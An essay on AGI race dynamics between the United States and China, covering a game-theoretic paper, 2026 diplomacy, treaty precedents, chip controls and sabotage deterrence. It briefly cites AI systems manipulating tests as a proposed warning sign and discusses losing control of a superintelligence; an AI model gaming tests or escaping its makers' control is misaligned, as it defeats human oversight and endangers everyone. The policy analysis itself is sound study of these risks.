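*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a government's own reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons to cooperate. According to the paper, the race makes sense only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if states are rational and know this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and derives three dangers from them.

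One risk of a race to AGI is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent may attack the leader's data centres before the leader can finish. The rival might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader could try to hide its progress, but this is unlikely to work for a project of this size. The rival might also hold back if it thought it could still win, but the race would have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

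Another danger is losing control of the system. A system that could defeat any military in the world could also defeat its makers' own. An advantage that large would probably come from a very sudden jump in capability, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control.

Even if a state avoids war and keeps control of its superintelligence, it may lose its political system, and this could happen even to a democracy that raced to protect democracy. The few people in charge of the superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

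Given these dangers, the paper concludes that both powers would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each should race only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The paper illustrates it with made-up payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table lists these last two in an unusual order, but its text makes the meaning clear.)

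If x is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back pays 10x, and racing pays 2x + (1 − x). Restraint is therefore better when

10x > 1 + x, or x > 1/9.

According to the paper, verification need not be perfect, because a state needs to be only a little over 11% confident that its rival will hold back. The paper gives little weight to promises alone, since no realistic penalty for breaking one could outweigh a state's survival. It also cites a war game in which states losing the race regularly turned to military conflict. The game's designers attributed this partly to the absence of a treaty protecting other states' autonomy once somebody had radically transformative AI. This suggests that promises about sovereignty, like the ones Forethought proposes, are worth having if states can make them credible.

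### What if racing alone pays?

The weak point is the low payoff of 2 for racing while the rival holds back. A lone racer has no close competitor, so it can take more time over safety, and if it succeeds it wins everything. If the payoff for racing alone is 9, the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back rises from 11% to 50%. If the payoff is 11, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does.

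*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states care about survival and not about dominance. But even such a state may race, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. Building is then the safer choice. A treaty that reduced the 20% to 5% would make restraint safer. But a government that put its own risk of losing control at 2% would still build under the treaty.

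Believing that superintelligence wins wars does not by itself make cooperation rational. A government also has to believe that racing alone would be very dangerous. The paper argues that the two beliefs go together, because a sudden leap in capability is both decisive and hard to control. That seems plausible, but the paper takes no position on how likely a loss of control is, and its conclusion depends on that probability. The objection therefore defeats the claim that every rational government in the race should want a deal, but the argument remains strong for officials who already hold both beliefs.

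The paper may also be too hopeful about verification. It draws on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. Inspections work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. In 2024, the paper expected superintelligence projects to meet both conditions. Since then, companies have trained some frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and they sell such models to ordinary businesses. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that much more efficient training would make control harder.

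Even if the argument succeeds, it supports restraint more than a joint project. In the paper's game, cooperating means not building superintelligence, which Forethought's project would eventually do. A rival state outside the project that saw the United States holding 52% of the vote would reasonably conclude that the Americans were racing with help from their allies.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a narrower bargain that a frightened state might find easier to accept. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the two powers to agree on when to slow down rather than how fast to go. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the amount of research that AI does by itself, or increasingly skilful attempts by AI systems to manipulate tests. When a sign appeared, both would slow or pause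 specified kinds of development. Cheating would have to be detectable and have consequences serious enough that each side preferred to comply. Neither power would have to join anything the other controlled, though each would have to accept some monitoring.

### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have agreed on very little. They held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington in September, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trump publicly played down the subject, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

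Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists, as item seven of the summit's results, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. An incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but it does not limit what either country builds.

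A few days later, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). No other government is a party to it.

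Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration from November. Joining a joint project would require a much larger commitment. Members of Forethought's project, for example, would have to ban all frontier training runs outside it. Since the two leading powers did not sign the declaration, they are unlikely to accept an obligation like that soon.

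Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

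The most definite result came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and leaves both countries free to develop it.

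None of these talks, accords or declarations creates a joint AGI project or commits either power to negotiate one. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Xi's call for coordination is more favorable to an agreement, but the country in second place has less to lose by asking for restraint, and he proposed no limits on Chinese development.

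The United States may currently be as likely as China to refuse a joint project. Forethought gives several reasons for it to accept: other countries would share the cost, their researchers would be more willing to help, and the United States would get chips first. American officials who expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet might join mainly to share the cost. Officials who expect an intelligence explosion might make much larger concessions, partly because other countries' threats would be more believable. Forethought thinks the second view makes a project more likely, but expects officials to hold something closer to the first.

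The terms that would reassure China would be hard for Washington to accept. A respected independent judge, or a way to enforce the treaty without American consent, would reduce the control that makes the project attractive to the United States.

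## What happened when major powers stayed outside earlier joint projects and bans?

Major powers have stayed outside joint projects and bans before, and some of these arrangements worked anyway. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed when the Soviet Union would not accept it. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought models its AGI project, succeeded without the Soviet Union. Two nuclear treaties have lasted for decades without some important states, and every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Much of the difference in outcomes comes from how much one outsider's success would harm everyone else.

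### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, license the rest and send inspectors into every country. The Security Council would punish violators, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect itself. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. Of the five cases, Baruch's plan is the closest to MAGIC, which would also allow dangerous work only inside one international body.

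Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. A telegram in the collection of the US State Department's Office of the Historian summarises it as a ban on making and using atomic weapons, with existing stocks to be destroyed.

According to *The Manhattan Project*, F. G. Gosling's history for the US Department of Energy, Baruch wanted international controls in place before each reduction in the American arsenal, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. Baruch's timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have had the Americans disarm before anyone could check what other countries were building. China could make a complaint similar to the Soviet Union's about the timing of Forethought's plan.

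The Soviet Union also objected that inspection was incompatible with national security, according to Time's later summary of the dispute. Its position then softened a little. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin's cables, cited in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* for the Wilson Center, show that a month later he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

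But the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto in the Security Council. In a speech reported in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko argued that Baruch's proposal would undermine the principle of unanimity among the five great powers. Both sides had a point, because a veto would let a great power block its own punishment, while giving it up would have left the Soviet Union exposed to punishment by a body in which the United States could usually find a majority. In the commission's vote on 31 December, for example, ten members were in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

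The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan had failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried on with their bomb programmes, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, though in July the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most probable date. During its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs, the United States had neither forced nor persuaded the Soviet Union to stop its programme.

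### Could better terms have persuaded Stalin?

Some historians blame Baruch. He based his plan on a State Department report that did not mention punishments or the veto, and he added provisions on both. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*, written during the negotiations, complained that he treated the slightest change to his plan as a sacrilege and gave Gromyko three days to agree to it. The magazine also doubted that the punishments would work, since a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse to be punished for it. If so, Baruch was risking the whole agreement for a clause that would have had little effect.

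Others think no terms would have brought the Soviet Union in. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway points out that Stalin's careful attention to the negotiations does not show that he wanted them to succeed. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative to the American plan served that purpose. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. In 1974, the historian Barton Bernstein assigned responsibility more evenly, concluding that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required.

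The pessimists seem to have the better case. Gromyko's remark is a late recollection from his son's book, but Stalin did run a crash programme and did not slow it down while his diplomats negotiated. A more flexible Baruch might have kept the talks going longer, but it is harder to imagine terms that would have made Stalin feel safe without a bomb while the Americans still knew how to make one.

The episode also suggests that a rival's proposals may not reveal its intentions. A government could call for a total ban, offer inspections that it could block and criticise the project's monopoly whether it sincerely wanted a better deal or had already decided to build its own AGI. What it was doing with its own programme in the meantime would be better evidence.

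### Intelsat and Intersputnik

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Members invested in a shared satellite system and paid to use it, and they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with about 60% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed at least 12.5% of the vote from other members, although in practice members took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

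The Soviet Union was invited to join Intelsat and declined. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a then-secret memorandum, lists three main Soviet objections. The Soviet Union would have had 0.5% of the votes, against 61% for the United States. Intelsat aimed to be the single global satellite system, which Soviet officials considered hostile to their own Molniya satellites. And only members of the International Telecommunication Union could sign, which excluded East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China. Hosková (1995), in *Intersputnik*, also names American dominance as the most important reason.

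The Soviet Union then organised a rival to Intelsat, called Intersputnik. It presented a draft agreement to its allies in 1967, and nine communist countries signed the final version in November 1971. Each member had one vote, unlike in Intelsat. The CIA expected this equality to be mostly for show, because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. During the first stage, until the end of 1973, members would test their ground stations on free Soviet channels, according to JAXA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik*.

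Intersputnik, the Soviet Union's own satellite system, never caught up with Intelsat. By May 1972 Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations, while the Soviet Union was still testing a prototype satellite. The prototype's orbit covered only the northern hemisphere well, so the satellite could not serve most of Africa, South America and Asia. The CIA concluded that Intersputnik would be mainly a regional network for exchanging television programmes and improving the Warsaw Pact's military communications.

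Intelsat would probably have survived even a much stronger rival than Intersputnik. Its members wanted to make telephone calls and exchange television pictures, which they could do whether or not another network existed. The United States also wanted prestige and influence in developing countries, and a stronger Intersputnik could have taken some of that away. It could also have won customers and lowered Intelsat's profits, but without making Intelsat's satellites dangerous or useless.

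The Soviet Union began to use Intelsat when it and the United States upgraded the hot line between Washington and Moscow. They agreed to run the line over both Intelsat and the Soviet satellite system. The Soviet Union would build an Intelsat-type ground station but would not have to deal formally with Intelsat.

Forethought reports that Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international communication satellites for more than a decade. The competition that eventually ended its dominance came from domestic satellites, regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, and fibre-optic cables, not from the Soviet Union. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. Intersputnik outlasted the Soviet Union. It had 22 members in 1995, when Hosková expected it to adopt weighted voting like Intelsat's, and now has 25.

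Intelsat also provides some evidence about whether the United States would keep a promise to share power later. In 1964, the United States promised to renegotiate later so that it could get a quick agreement on favourable terms. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40% and required the American company that managed the system to hand over that role by 1979. The United States kept its promise, but it still needed its partners because a satellite is of little use without ground stations in other countries. A government that controlled AGI might need its partners far less by the time it had to renegotiate.

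Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than communication satellites, but argues that Intelsat is still a useful model. That is reasonable for voting rules and investment shares, but Intelsat's example is much less reassuring about holdouts, because it never had to survive an outsider that could seriously harm its members.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

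The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

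India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let China keep its nuclear weapons but required India to have none. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998. Pakistan stayed out because India did, and tested its own weapons a few weeks after India's 1998 tests. Israel, which also never joined, has not confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts believe it built them in the 1960s. North Korea joined, but announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested its first bomb three years later.

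The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The NPT isn't the only reason, since many countries that could have built bombs relied on American protection instead. Still, most governments evidently think the treaty is worth having even without those four states.

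The Non-Proliferation Treaty survives partly because each holdout threatens some countries much more than others. India's bomb was a serious threat to Pakistan but hardly changed the security of Brazil or Sweden, which still benefited when their own neighbours stayed unarmed. Countries that did feel threatened could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. But one country's bomb can also lead others to build their own. China's bomb gave India a reason to build one, and India's then gave Pakistan a reason to do the same. China is also widely thought to have given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, when China was still outside the treaty.

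France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect. The treaty let both countries keep their weapons, and France had already said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed. Joining therefore required little of them, so their example gives supporters of an AGI project only limited reason to hope that a holdout will eventually join. India, Pakistan and Israel would have to disarm to join, and none of them has joined. A multinational AGI project that started without China might later face the same choice. It could admit China with its own AGI programme intact and give up the project's monopoly, or demand that China close the programme, which China would probably refuse to do.

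Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the NPT's 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after the 2015 and 2022 conferences had failed over other regional disputes. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. These disputes concern members at least as much as the states that never joined.

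### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty, that had nuclear power stations or research reactors. The rule protects members from having to give up testing while a capable rival continues, but it also lets any one of the 44 hold up the treaty for everybody. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.95^44, or about 10%.

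Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after opponents argued that it would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Small countries have continued to join, and in July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). This brought the treaty no closer to taking effect, because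 Tonga isn't one of the 44.

Yet nearly everyone has stopped testing. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty. Since it opened for signature, the only confirmed tests have been by three countries that had not signed it. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times, most recently in September 2017.

The nuclear test ban has therefore worked better than many bans that are legally in force, even though it is not. One explanation is that a major nuclear power now gains little from a single test. The United States, for instance, already has data from more than a thousand explosions. A test would also give rivals an excuse to resume testing, and they could do so before the first country had gained much. When North Korea tests, other countries are worse off, but they don't immediately lose their security.

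The CTBT's monitoring stations already operate, but its short-notice inspections cannot begin until the missing ratifications bring the treaty into force. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small test explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. The available seismic data are inconclusive, and nobody has the right to inspect the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

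Suspicion could undo the informal ban even if nobody has cheated. In October 2025, Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing. His energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and there had been none by late September 2026. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia has also threatened to resume testing, and that both Russia and China deny the American accusations.

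### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Free-riding could have badly weakened it, especially because a country outside it could take over the business that members gave up.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They later extended the restrictions to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the same limits. Forethought's "good standing" for countries outside its project follows the same principle.

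Trade restrictions can make joining more attractive as membership grows. Suppose that a country saves 10 by ignoring the limits, and would lose 25 if the whole world refused to trade with it in these goods. If members account for a share m of that trade, staying outside costs the country 25m. It does better to join when

25m > 10, or m > 0.4.

Outsiders have little reason to join below 40%, but above it each new member gives the rest another reason to follow. Members also had a selfish reason to enforce the restrictions, which protected their own industries from competitors that ignored the rules.

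China and India first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and that substitutes were expensive. The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members also created a fund to pay those countries' additional costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. Chemical companies had developed substitutes in the meantime, so complying was much less of a sacrifice than it had first appeared.

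The protocol also avoided the CTBT's ratification problem. It needed ratification by only eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, and it took effect about fifteen months after the first signatures. Covering that share was a good start on the ozone problem. An AGI treaty could set a similar threshold for compute, but the United States alone has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity by the estimate given earlier. The treaty could therefore take effect without China, and its members would have a legal ban but no monopoly.

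Cheating did limited damage too. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and air measurements later showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. The episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, but the cuts made everywhere else still helped.

### What would an outsider's success do to everyone else?

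A country outside the ozone agreement does damage in proportion to its emissions, so if it produces 5% of them, the others can still prevent about 95% of the harm. Intelsat's members lost almost nothing to Intersputnik, the Soviet-led satellite network. Each new nuclear power reduces the benefits of the NPT, mostly for its neighbours and rivals. Of these four, only the Baruch Plan needed every country to take part, because it aimed for a world in which no state had the bomb, and one Soviet test was enough to defeat that aim.

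Where AGI fits among earlier joint projects and bans depends on how hard alignment is and whether the first AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage over every other state.

| | No decisive advantage | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is easy** | Like Intelsat in commerce, and like the NPT in military matters | Like the Baruch Plan, with more to lose |
| **Alignment is hard** | No good precedent if one unsafe system could cause a global disaster | No good precedent |

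If alignment is easy and nobody gains a decisive advantage, a country that stays outside the project is mostly a competitor. Members would keep their own AGI, their profits and their share of the votes even after that country built AGI too. They would have to worry about its weapons, as they do about nuclear weapons now, but deterrence might work. The project could go ahead without China and still give its members most of the promised benefits.

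The Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly, but it did not let Stalin conquer the United States, which had more bombs. If AGI gave a decisive advantage to the first side to build it, however, the second could lose everything. Each side would therefore have Stalin's reason for refusing to stop, and probably a stronger one.

When alignment is hard, a holdout can do the most damage by failing to align its AGI. In all five earlier cases, outsiders kept control of what they built, including the Soviet Union's bombs and Intersputnik's satellites. But a misaligned AGI could harm its makers and everyone else, even countries whose own systems are safe. Those countries would do better if they could contain an unsafe system, which is more plausible if no AGI gives a decisive advantage.

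If AGI is hard to align, a bargain to stop building it becomes more likely in one respect. Stalin had no reason to fear that his own bomb would turn against him, so giving it up offered him little protection that he could not get by building it. A government that feared its own AGI would need less trust in its rival before it stopped, but evidence from weaker systems would have to convince it of the danger before it finished building.

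## Can members slow or stop a state that stays outside?

Members of a joint project can probably stop a small state from building AGI by refusing to sell it chips. They can slow China down, but nothing so far suggests they could stop it without risking war. The table lists their tools in order of severity.

| Tool | What it acts on | How fast it works | Who could resist it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips and chip-making machines | Growth of the holdout's compute | Months for chips, years for machines | A state with its own chip industry or good smugglers |
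| Closing remote access | Compute the holdout rents abroad | Days to months | A state with enough chips at home |
| Barring citizens from assisting | Expertise | Slowly, since people keep what they know | A state with many researchers of its own |
| Trade sanctions | The government's willingness to continue | Years | A large economy, or one that sells something members need |
| Cyber interference | The holdout's AI project | Hours to weeks, until repaired | A state with good defences or the means to retaliate |
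| Physical attack | Data centres and their power supply | At once, until rebuilt | A nuclear-armed state |

### Chips and chip-making machines

Refusing to sell chips to a state outside the project works gradually, because the state keeps the chips it already has. Refusing to sell it chip-making machines takes even longer to work, because its existing factories keep running and fall behind only as the rest of the industry gets better equipment.

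The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but not consistently. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the government issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 and announced that May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the government began to judge licence applications for exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A holdout can wait if it expects the rules to change, but it would have to take a treaty among supplier countries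 more seriously, because a treaty would be harder to relax than one government's regulations.

After four years of controls, Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. MIRI's draft agreement put the gap at about six months in late 2025, close to Finke's estimate of seven. The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, who might have caught up if they had unlimited chips.

The controls have probably helped Chinese chip-makers by holding back their strongest competitor. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Chinese firms now have more than half the market, but Nvidia still dominates frontier training (Li, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026). Huawei plans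 to sell its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. It is also developing its own memory, which could reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, though its chips still trail Nvidia's best (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

These market shares can make China look more self-sufficient than it is. Huawei's share can rise because Nvidia sells less in China, even if the country has too few chips.

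### Rented chips

A developer can avoid an embargo by renting chips in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. The Commerce Department agency that issued the rule says existing restrictions should also apply to companies that access American chips remotely (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

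The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in three months. That is more than MAGIC would allow, but about a fortieth of a run of 10^26. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a Chinese developer can't easily divide one large run among many small sites, though it could run separate experiments at each.

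Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but one source said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

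Chips are only part of Z.AI's difficulty. Its model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing others from distilling their models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A joint project that sold access to its models would have to guard against such uses of their output as well as against smuggling.

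The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combined effect of the two crackdowns as dire. But Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If that is true, the shortage has already pushed the company towards methods that need fewer chips.

### Slowing is different from stopping

Moonshot's estimate gives a rough idea of what slowing a rival is worth. Suppose the project is L months ahead, and the holdout advances at a fraction r of the project's speed. If the project continues for t months and then pauses, the holdout needs

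(L + (1 − r)t) / r

months to catch up. With a lead of seven months and a holdout at half speed, the project can pause for 14 months if it stops at once, or 26 months if it first continues for a year. The figure of 14 is close to the 13 months that the catch-up formula gave for a China whose compute had stopped growing.

The estimate depends on two doubtful assumptions: that each Moonshot release brings the same improvement as before, and that the company is typical of China. It is also only a forecast, which sources passed on a week after the rule took effect.

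A pause of one or two years would be valuable if alignment were moderately hard. But to gain a ten-year pause, the project would first have to run at full speed for nearly nine years, and it would presumably reach dangerous systems long before then. The project can pause for as long as it wants only if the holdout has stopped completely (r = 0). Chip controls can't stop China completely, because it makes some chips itself and can improve its algorithms.

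### People and trade

Members can also forbid their citizens to help the outside state. American law already limits Americans' support for advanced chip production in China, and *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes October 2023 rules that refined those limits.

MIRI's draft treaty would require members to make it illegal for their people and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned AI research anywhere. The ban would cover, for instance, a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work, so governments could keep track of many of them. Members could also pay researchers to do safer work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994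 by funding peaceful projects for former Soviet weapons scientists.

Such a ban might deprive a small state of the expertise it needs. It would affect China much less, since China trains large numbers of AI researchers itself.

Trade sanctions put pressure on a government but don't directly disable its AI programme. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from most UN sanctions, but that was almost nine years after the UN first imposed them. Members trying to prevent an intelligence explosion might not have that long.

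China can impose sanctions of its own. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced new controls on exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronics and weapons. Each side then suspended its measures for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The American rule had lasted six weeks. A coalition might withstand such pressure for longer, but China could offer exemptions to the members most dependent on its exports.

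### Sabotage and attack

Cyber interference and physical attack are the fastest tools, but the holdout can repair the damage. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran's programme survived, and in June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

An AI project may recover from an attack more quickly than a nuclear one. A frontier data centre can take as little as four months to build, so destroying one might delay the holdout by less than a year if it can replace the chips. The loss is much more serious if it can't. An attack would therefore work best against a state that members had already cut off from chips, but such a state would also pose the least danger.

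### "Superintelligence Strategy"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their theory of deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

A state that races to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, so the rivals have a strong reason to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think they could, because AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to defend. No defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. A state that understands this should expect its bid for dominance to fail, and so should not make one.

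This deterrence would not need a long treaty negotiation, but states would have to maintain it. Each side should know which actions would provoke which responses, and data centres should be far from cities. Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand those inspections.

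### The holdout can make the same threat

This argument applies to a joint project as much as to a holdout. Hendrycks and colleagues classify an international consortium as a less-discussed version of the monopoly strategy. They mainly criticize an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they say satellites could easily observe and China would not accept. China might see Forethought's project, with its American majority, in much the same way.

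Forethought's plan to spread data centres across several countries would make the project harder to destroy in one strike, but it would also give a holdout more governments to pressure. If each founder can use a kill switch alone, the holdout only needs to frighten one of them into using it. The holdout could also call its citizens home, and if it is China, they might be a large fraction of the project's best researchers.

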